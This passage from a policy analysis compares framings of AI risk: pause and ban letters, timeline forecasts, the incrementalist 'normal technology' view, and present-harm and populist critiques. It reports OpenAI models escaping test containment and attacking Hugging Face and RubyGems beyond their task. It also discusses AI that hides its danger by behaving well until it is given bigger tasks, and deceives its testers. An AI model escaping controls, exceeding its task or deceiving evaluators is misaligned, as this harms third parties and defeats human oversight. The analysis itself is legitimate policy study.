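OpenAI has accepted part of this reasoning for its own work. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make such arguments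 as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

### From a pause to a ban

People who hold this frame have tried to build public pressure mainly through short statements with many signatures. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories also gave reasons that had little to do with extinction, such as propaganda and lost jobs. They wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, but no leading laboratory paused.

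Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority worldwide, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement called for no particular policy, which probably helped attract them, since a chief executive who would never accept a pause could still agree about priorities. In frame analysis terms, it offered a diagnosis and a reason to act but no remedy.

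The next big statement proposed a drastic remedy. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition on superintelligence* announced a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The 2023 letter had named a minimum number of months, but this ban had no end date and might never end. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that it was not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

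More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed the call to ban superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist, as a signatory. The organisers' announcement listed economic displacement, lost freedoms, lost dignity and national security before extinction. This frame extension gave people who doubted the loss-of-control argument other reasons to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people that argument persuaded.

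In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, warned that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow such research deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that no one currently has the means to make all of them slow down together.

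### The evidence of 2026

Forecasts are one reason for the new urgency. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in July they revised this to about 75 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed.

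By November they had changed a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

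Much of this change depends on one estimate. METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, judged that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which put the company five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, and at the low end the same calculation puts AI's contribution at only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because of the urgency and said their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would overturn the main conclusions.

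The incidents at OpenAI are more concrete than any forecast. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests of their hacking ability. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI tightened its security, but Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, that the upgrades were insufficient. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

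Holders of the frame can cite the attack on Hugging Face as an early case of a system treating containment as an obstacle. But OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking abilities fully, and both the weaker safeguards and the hacking task made an attack more likely. The incident is better evidence that containment is difficult than that the models had lasting goals of their own. OpenAI also noticed the September escape, stopped work and started again with stronger controls. Engineers normally learn from failures this way, but MIRI fears that this process will stop working once the systems are smarter than the engineers.

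### Ban, pause, speed limit or test

The same diagnosis has led people to at least four remedies.

| Remedy | Supporters | What would lift or loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | MIRI; signatories of the October 2025 statement | Scientific consensus that it is safe, and for the 2025 signatories public support too |
| Temporary pause | Signatories of the March 2023 letter | Time for shared safety rules, at least six months |
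| Limits on pace or capability | Amodei; Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | For Altman and Brockman, evidence of enough safeguards at each threshold |
| Mandatory testing and disclosure | Amodei; OpenAI | Nothing, though the rules would change as models improve |

MIRI wants a worldwide ban with tight control over the hardware. Its first step would be an "off switch". Governments would track advanced chips, confine frontier AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and agree on who could order a shutdown. MIRI hopes this will appeal to people who reject a full ban, because governments could also use the switch in smaller emergencies, such as bots spreading false information during an epidemic. This is an attempt at frame bridging, since people who care only about ordinary emergencies could support the same infrastructure.

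In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a halt or pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, that AI will bring great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. But he thinks the industry should slow down during the most dangerous stretch. He proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people), and powers to pace frontier development. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls in place.

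Anthropic has begun to slow its AI development a little. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's account of delaying the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and he calls it very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

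Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day, 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that human control is both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how far it exceeds people. Laboratories would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower scores are better. The measure is simple, but it may miss much of what a model can do with tools or after further training on particular tasks.

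OpenAI argues that cautious laboratories need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and says its September pause had "a real competitive cost". *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The November proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it.

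The deepest disagreement is over whether careful engineering with methods like today's can make superintelligence safe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) calls Amodei's view the "Operational Excellence Theory" of alignment and objects that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with current systems but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for future ones. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a leading company's safety practices. Mowshowitz answers that a company racing to stay in front also pushes its rivals to build faster.

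People's views on whether safety is achievable largely settle what they think of the other remedies. If it is achievable, it matters who builds superintelligence first, and a pause that lets China catch up could be worse than no pause. MIRI thinks no one would control a superintelligence, so people in a democracy that built one would die along with everyone else. People divide over testing in a similar way. An outside evaluator is very useful if dangerous models behave dangerously when tested, but much less useful if the worst ones behave well until it is too late. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but MIRI would ask how anyone could be sure that the monitoring worked.

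### Objections and replies

Many critics call all this speculation. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and a theory in which good behaviour may be a disguise is hard to refute. Amodei replies, in a passage Lawfare quotes, that people have to plan under uncertainty and that an honest search for evidence "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". MIRI, by contrast, thinks no amount of testing on weaker systems could show that a superintelligence was friendly. But it does make some nearer-term predictions, such as that models will become more persistent and better at deceiving testers as they take on longer tasks. If models became much more capable and neither happened, its argument would look weaker.

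In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) suggests that the focus on rogue AI leads many people to wrongly dismiss the whole risk, because they find rogue AI implausible. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would bring, which would make dangerous technologies easier to create even if the AI obeyed its users. On this view, making AI more obedient may bring catastrophic capabilities closer, and solving alignment would not be enough. Other critics object that warnings about catastrophic risk distract from harms AI is already causing, and a later chapter tests that claim.

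Another complaint is that the argument is too deterministic. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since what developers and governments do changes the odds. He has also accused pessimists of a hidden assumption that a powerful AI would pursue only one narrow goal. One reply in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion, is that pessimists argued for this conclusion openly and carefully. MIRI's case may not need such a strong claim anyway, because a system with many goals, none of which included human welfare, would still compete with people for resources. MIRI also thinks governments can prevent the catastrophe by stopping development, which is arguably a less deterministic view than Amodei's belief that nobody can stop the race.

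The frame can also look like a case for rule by experts. The October 2025 statement would give scientists an effective veto over a technology that could affect everyone, but it does not specify which scientists count or how they would vote. MIRI says any crash programme to solve alignment would need to answer only to experts willing to reject every bad proposal. Supporters can reply that the statement also requires public buy-in, while a few executives now make these decisions without having to obtain it. That is a fair answer to the companies, but it does not explain what should happen if the public and the scientists disagree.

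The objection about money applies mainly to the AI labs. Quartz wrote that an earlier Amodei essay on the dangers of AI "also reads as a positioning statement", and Landymore mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of AI as if someone else were building it. Warning that AI is enormously dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. MIRI has no AI product to sell, although like any nonprofit it needs donors. It accuses the labs of playing down the danger and says their safety work often seems to serve as a "fig leaf" against regulation.

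A better test of the companies' motives is whether their proposals would work against their own interests. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that any federal law should mostly leave states free to go further and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company looking for easy legal protection would be unlikely to ask for either. OpenAI's proposal is harder to judge because how much it would restrict the company depends on where the limits are and who enforces them. Brockman, who co-wrote it, has also backed Leading the Future, the political network that opposes strict AI rules.

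## The incrementalist frame: manage AI through ordinary institutions

Incrementalists expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but they think this will take decades because people and organisations change slowly. Many in the other two camps expect it within a few years. If the incrementalists are right, governments have time to deal with harms as they appear, and should use that time to make courts, regulators and standards bodies work better.

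### Muddling through

The idea is much older than the debate about AI. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagined an official making policy on inflation. In theory, the official would rank every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings. The official would then compare every possible policy, from abolishing markets to abolishing all public controls, and choose the one that best served those values.

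Lindblom, an American political scientist, argued that this works only for very simple problems. Most officials instead pick a modest goal, such as keeping prices level, and compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy. They try one, see what happens and compare again. Lindblom called this "successive limited comparisons", and *Assessing incrementalism* stresses that in his account officials never stop remaking policy. He did not think officials would overlook much that mattered, because every important interest has a watchdog that will complain.

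Incrementalism suits a technology that nobody understands well, because officials can learn from a small step and usually reverse it. But it works badly if some interests have no watchdog or if a step turns out to be irreversible, and both problems come up with AI.

### From capability to daily use

The best-known incrementalist account of AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The essay describes AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

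Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Second, companies turn it into products. Third, people start to use those products. Fourth, organisations, laws and working habits change to take advantage of the technology. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in the first does not remove the delays in the other three.

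Their main historical example is the electric factory. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The benefits came after owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways their makers do not foresee. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of the tool's inputs was whether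 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors had already identified.

They also distinguish access from use. One survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. These figures are too old to show current use, but they show that a product can reach millions of people long before it changes their work.

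### Why resilience and not a ban

Slow adoption mainly supports a forecast about jobs and growth. For safety, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a separate argument about power. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they think people can decide how much power a capable system gets. An operator can restrict which files and accounts the system can reach, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and have it stop automatically when something goes wrong.

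Incrementalists would deal with misuse in a similar way. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so training a model to refuse would block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

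Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience: preparing society to absorb shocks and recover from them. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI through policies such as licences or a ban on open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build these models is already widespread and that training costs keep falling, so governments would need ever harsher enforcement. Restrictions would also leave a few companies in control, and a flaw in one company's model could affect every product built on it.

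They also object on moral grounds, arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They put catastrophic misalignment in this category and call it a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

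The asteroid example is less reassuring than intended. Astronomers had seven years and could observe the asteroid without bringing it closer, but researchers may find out whether superintelligence is dangerous partly by building systems that come closer and closer to it.

### What incrementalists want governments to do

Most of the proposals extend something governments already do:

- **Enforce existing law.** Regulators of medicine, aviation and finance already have authority over risky products, whether or not those products use AI.
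- **Write rules for particular sectors.** After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American markets got new circuit breakers to halt trading. With self-driving cars, regulators can revoke a licence. Cruise lost one and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo.
- **Audit AI systems.** Auditors would check a system before release and periodically afterwards, and operators would monitor it in between.
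- **Require incident reports.** Companies would have to report failures, and the law would protect whistleblowers. The AI Incident Database, a public record of failures, draws on news stories and so misses whatever journalists do not cover.
- **Strengthen existing agencies.** They would get more technical staff and clearer powers. Rules can also speed adoption, as when drone registrations rose rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration regulated small drones in 2016.

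Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements for developers, which some states have since made law.

Calls to use existing law grew louder in September 2026, after the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, called mass panic "the most hostile setting for sound public policy" and asked why anyone should panic "when you could just use existing laws". They suspected that the companies might really be interested in slowing down because they were spending money so fast, and described Amodei's suggestion that the largest firms coordinate as a step towards a cartel. Antitrust law already restricts agreements among competitors to limit production, so a coordinated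 slowdown might need an exemption from one of the laws that incrementalists want to enforce.

Some libertarians make almost the same demand. *Radical Optionality* describes writers such as Adam Thierer, who would limit the government to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. Andreessen also relies on existing law. An appeal to existing law is therefore weak evidence of a speaker's frame. Support for giving agencies the staff, information and powers to enforce that law is better evidence.

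One case that Wimbish and Dayen mention suggests that existing law is not enough. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Hacking is illegal, but criminal law usually depends on intent, and it does not require a developer to warn other companies. If OpenAI had been required to report the first attack promptly, possible targets might have been better prepared for the second. This is a good argument for mandatory incident reporting, which would probably require a new law.

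### What the state committees wrote

American states have mostly approached AI in this way. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied all the state AI committee reports they could find, 18 in total, published between 2020 and 2025. Fifteen of the committees listed responsible governance as an aim, and eleven listed economic growth. The reports presented AI as unavoidable and governance as a way to reduce its risks. They rarely considered slowing or refusing adoption, and New Jersey's committee warned that "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay."

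Migineishvili and colleagues compared the risks in these reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, which draws on 65 documents, mostly academic.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
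| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees. The repository draws on documents that classify AI risks, which would naturally cover more of them than a state report that might be only five pages long. The reports also came out before the incidents of 2026. Even so, it is striking that none mentioned the danger that people with the risk-focused frame consider most important.

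The incrementalist frame may not be why the committees left out superintelligence. Many had to advise on how state agencies should use AI, and a state has little reason to discuss superintelligence when it is buying a chatbot for its benefits office. The choice of witnesses probably mattered too. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside participants, 19 from industry and three from civic groups. With so few civic groups represented, Lindblom's belief that every interest has a watchdog seems wrong here.

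Many of the recommendations were also vague. Arkansas proposed to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI" without specifying which ones, and several states mainly called for more study. Migineishvili and colleagues cite a finding by Parinandi and colleagues that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. But states that already wanted such laws may have been more likely to set up a committee.

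Narayanan and Kapoor would approve of the committees' attention to how people use AI. They would disagree that AI's spread is inevitable, because their theory depends on people and institutions deciding how far to adopt it.

### How the argument changed in 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson challenged the theory's weakest point in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which asked whether AI is normal. He accepted that it would change the labour market slowly but thought its risks might justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) and acknowledged that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

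A criminal can use a new hacking tool on the day it appears, while a hospital may take months to install a fix. The slow adoption that protects workers from sudden change can therefore leave defenders exposed, and incrementalists seem to underestimate this risk.

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an intervention as more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before harm has occurred, burdens companies that did not directly cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They do not reject every such measure. Evaluations before release could give defenders more time if done well, but they estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They want governments to use those months to help schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix their weaknesses.

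They also concede that the US government is bad at this kind of work. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the president can restrict AI companies almost unilaterally. Restriction is also "morally satisfying" because the companies that create the risk bear the burden. In frame analysis terms, incrementalists have a detailed prognosis but weak motivational framing, because proposals such as faster software patching at hospitals give people no one to be angry with.

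The name has helped with other audiences. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, thought "AI as Normal Technology" could become a catchphrase for lawyers and policy specialists. The reviewer also expected people to misread the word "normal", and Narayanan and Kapoor have since spent much of their time explaining that they are not AI sceptics.

By November they were putting more weight on reform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation to study AI progress and what slows its effects. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. For example, they agree that clinical trials will limit how quickly AI can produce cures, but they also ask how regulators could make trials faster.

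### Fast capability, slower results

Evidence from 2026 supports part of the theory and counts against another part. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

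That is hard to reconcile with some of the 2025 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness because they test what is easy to measure, such as exam questions. The index tests paid work, and scores rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. At least for digital projects where mistakes do little harm, capable models became useful much faster than one would expect from their history of electricity.

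Adoption is a different matter, because an agent that falls short on almost six projects in ten still needs someone to check its work. In his July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan explained why average scores can mislead here. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, so a company could safely assign it those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task, which would make it much less useful. His team found that models' accuracy had risen dramatically over about two years, but their reliability by only five or ten percentage points.

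Software is the best test so far because programmers adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Narayanan gives a possible explanation in his talk, where he estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work, and that AI has done little to shorten the rest, which includes working out what customers need and taking responsibility for what the company ships.

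A rough calculation fits this quite well. If coding takes a third of the time and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, total time falls to about 79 percent and output rises by about 27 percent. Even if coding took no time, output would rise by only 50 percent. The close match is partly luck, since the 180 percent figure was the largest effect and measured activity rather than speed. The limit on output would disappear if AI could also do the other two thirds of the work.

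AI developers themselves may still be quick to use AI, because they can put a new model to work on the day they finish training it, without a regulator's approval or a customer's consent. The 2025 guide says that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal tests. An incrementalist can fairly answer that this was a failure of ordinary computer security, but it still means regulators cannot wait until a product reaches the public.

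### Errors that cannot be undone

The most serious objection to incrementalism is that it depends on people surviving their mistakes and learning from them. If the first serious failure of a very capable system left humans permanently without control, they could not use the lesson to write a better rule. MIRI's point about the first critical try is a version of this objection. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* criticizes the theory on related grounds, rejecting both the claim that people can control AI without aligning it and the practice of labelling some risks speculative and then giving them low priority.

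Narayanan and Kapoor reply that resilience includes preparing before harm occurs. They also think a catastrophe would require many failures in a row, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would stop using it long before anyone let it run a factory. Bans can also fail suddenly. If someone found a much cheaper way to train powerful models, a country that had relied on keeping them scarce would have few other defences.

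The reply is convincing for systems that make visible mistakes while they are still weak, but less so for a system that deliberately behaves well on small tasks until it is given a bigger one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals, though developers still cannot explain much of what they find there.

Open models create a conflict within the incrementalist frame. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to cautiously encourage them because they spread power and help defenders, though they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They also advise governments to be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. By Lindblom's standard, releasing one is therefore a much larger step than waiting a few months.

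Narayanan now accepts that full recursive self-improvement may need safeguards in advance. In a September 2026 post, he argued that people will stay in control as long as they check AI's work at enough points, but that this "can break" under full recursive self-improvement. He called that process a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. He still doubts that it would lead to superintelligence, although the 2025 guide says the whole theory is more likely to be wrong if it happens. Amodei wants a legal speed limit to prevent recursive self-improvement, so the two could support the same clause in a bill while disagreeing about how much danger it would avert.

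## Present harm and corporate power: views the three camps leave out

Accelerationists, incrementalists and people who fear losing control of AI argue mostly about how soon AI will become very powerful and how early governments should act. Two other groups focus first on who has power. Present-harms critics, mainly scholars and campaigners, prioritize current injustices such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. AI populists, on the left and the right, object to the power of AI companies over ordinary people.

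### The case from present harm

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, exactly a year after what she calls an "ouster" from Google. On its website, DAIR attributes the harms of "so-called AI" to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". MIRI also criticises the companies, but the danger it describes comes mainly from systems whose goals nobody knows how to choose.

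DAIR's research philosophy, *Towards truly community-centered research*, presents seven principles as questions for researchers to ask themselves. Under these principles, people harmed by a technology should lead the research on it, and researchers should share money and credit with them. Researchers should study the people who run technology companies as well as the people those companies affect. In one example of a good partnership, a union collecting pay data from its members works with a graduate student writing about wage discrimination in Bangladesh. Gebru argues that people have come to see AI as "both inevitable and beyond our control", and that communities could prevent much of the harm if they took part from the start.

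AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, challenges warnings about superintelligence more directly. Its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) accepts that long-term risks are real but objects to how many people reason about them. One objection is that people who assume superintelligence is coming stop asking what kinds of AI the public wants and ask only how to make superintelligence safe.

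Loi and colleagues object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions, on which Bostrom bases his argument for delay. They say the probabilities in longtermist calculations are personal judgements, usually from polls of experts, unlike the probability of a coin landing heads, which comes from repeated trials. They add that the calculations leave out rights, which in their view no amount of benefit elsewhere can outweigh. The calculations also favour dangers that are easy to model. Human rights abuses might weaken democracies until they could no longer cooperate against a threat to everyone, but longtermists pay much less attention to that route to catastrophe.

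These objections count against longtermism more than against the risk-focused frame as a whole. The earlier calculation that a year's delay could be worth the lives lost counted only people alive today. MIRI and the signatories of the October 2025 statement want governments to prohibit superintelligence, so they evidently don't think it is inevitable. The point about personal judgements is stronger, since neither Hinton's 10 percent nor MIRI's 90 percent comes from observed frequencies. But a government still has to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk, even if it declines to estimate it.

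### Why this is not incrementalism

Some of AlgorithmWatch's work would suit an incrementalist. It is developing methods to assess how an AI system affects fundamental rights, and its research on elections in Germany and Switzerland found that chatbots' safeguards against misinformation did not reliably recognise regional candidates.

The disagreement is partly about institutions. Lindblom expected every important interest to have a watchdog, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen existing agencies. Present-harms critics think the people most harmed by AI often have the weakest watchdogs, so better-staffed agencies might still serve people who already have influence. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, describes the aim in *Our Strategy* as moving power from the technology industry to communities and movements.

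Critics also want people to be able to refuse a technology outright. Suppose a police force's face recognition software misidentifies Black people more often than white people. An incrementalist would probably require an audit and a more accurate product. A critic might answer that more accurate software would only let the police watch Black neighbourhoods more effectively, and that the city should not buy it. In the 2022 version of its philosophy, DAIR treats a decision not to build something as a legitimate result of research. Cifor, Garcia and colleagues make refusal their main principle in *The Feminist Data Manifest-NO* and pair it with commitments to build alternatives. The state committees in the previous chapter rarely considered refusal.

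MIRI also supports refusal, but it wants governments to ban one class of system everywhere because of what such systems could do to everyone, whereas DAIR would let communities reject particular uses because of how those uses affect them. Someone would then have to decide who speaks for a community, since some residents of the neighbourhood in the example might want the cameras. DAIR asks its own researchers how they decide whom to listen to and trust. That is a sensible question for a research institute, but a city council would need a rule for answering it.

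Maréchal (2026) goes much further in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, calling the beliefs of many AI billionaires a cult and their politics "technofascism". Maréchal argues that they want to automate away human labour and replace democracy with rule by the very rich. The essay uses TESCREAL, a label from Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, for a bundle of seven overlapping ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. The label helps trace where ideas came from, but it is less useful for predicting what people want governments to do, because it covers both investors who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and many of the people who want to ban it.

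### "AI safety" as a defence against regulation

Critics also accuse companies of using safety work to avoid regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 study of file-sharing networks, whose designers wrote software that made copyright law hard to enforce. Wu distinguished ways of avoiding the law from ways of changing it, and Yew and Judge find both in AI.

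End-to-end encryption is one of their examples of avoidance. A company that cannot read its users' messages cannot hand them to investigators, and does not have to decide when to do so. Google made a related argument in its comments on the draft AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. It wanted developers to prioritise technologies that protect privacy, and said these would make it difficult to show compliance with the draft's rules on datasets.

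Yew and Judge's main example of changing the law is the science of testing AI models. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent" and that officials should help them mature. A year later, in response to SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable models, Anthropic argued that the immaturity of this science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that such statements direct regulators towards voluntary standards, with the companies as the technical authorities. Deepak P. (2024) adds in *AI Safety* that talk of safety can give exploitative systems a "veneer of safety".

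Yew and Judge say that the safety techniques may well protect people, and encryption clearly does. They claim the techniques also have a second effect, which can occur whatever the company intended. Their argument is more plausible because it doesn't depend on bad faith, but it also doesn't establish that a company's position is wrong. Anthropic, for example, could have been right in 2024 that the tests were too immature to write into law, even though saying so also served its interests.

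People who worry about catastrophe reply that the critics have picked the wrong opponent. *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, points to the lobbyists working for companies and investors that opposed regulation, including Andreessen's lobbyists, about ten full-time AI lobbyists at IBM and thirty lobbyists at Meta. The critics' own evidence partly supports this. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* criticizes the US government for letting industry expertise lead its approach to AI safety, but it also reports that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, which would have imposed only basic documentation and review on a narrow class of models. Companies would have had less reason to fight a bill meant to address catastrophic risk if talk of catastrophe mainly protected them from regulation.

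Companies can welcome voluntary tests and still resist compulsory ones, so a better check is what a company says once the tests improve. Amodei, who signed Anthropic's 2024 letter, now wants Congress to require testing, outside evaluators and a limit on the speed of self-improvement. His position is hard to explain if "too early" was only an excuse, although Anthropic may also expect to pass tests that its rivals would fail. It also weakens Loi and colleagues' claim that a focus on long-term risk leaves current business models alone, since a legal limit on training would restrict what the companies can sell.

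People who worry about capture can still disagree about whether to regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives much the same explanation of capture as the critics do, that lawmakers who know they lack expertise get it from the dominant companies, which have their own interests. But it uses the point to warn against hasty regulation, as Andreessen does. Yew and Judge want regulators to examine companies' business incentives more closely, which would probably require more independent experts.

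### The populist diagnosis: who controls AI

In *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, Gage (2026) summarises the AI populists' belief as "the problem is who controls AI, not the technology". Gage uses the name for a left-wing faction whose political groups draw on technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Gage lists "MAGA Populists" separately, on the right, though they share some of the left-wing faction's suspicion of large technology companies.

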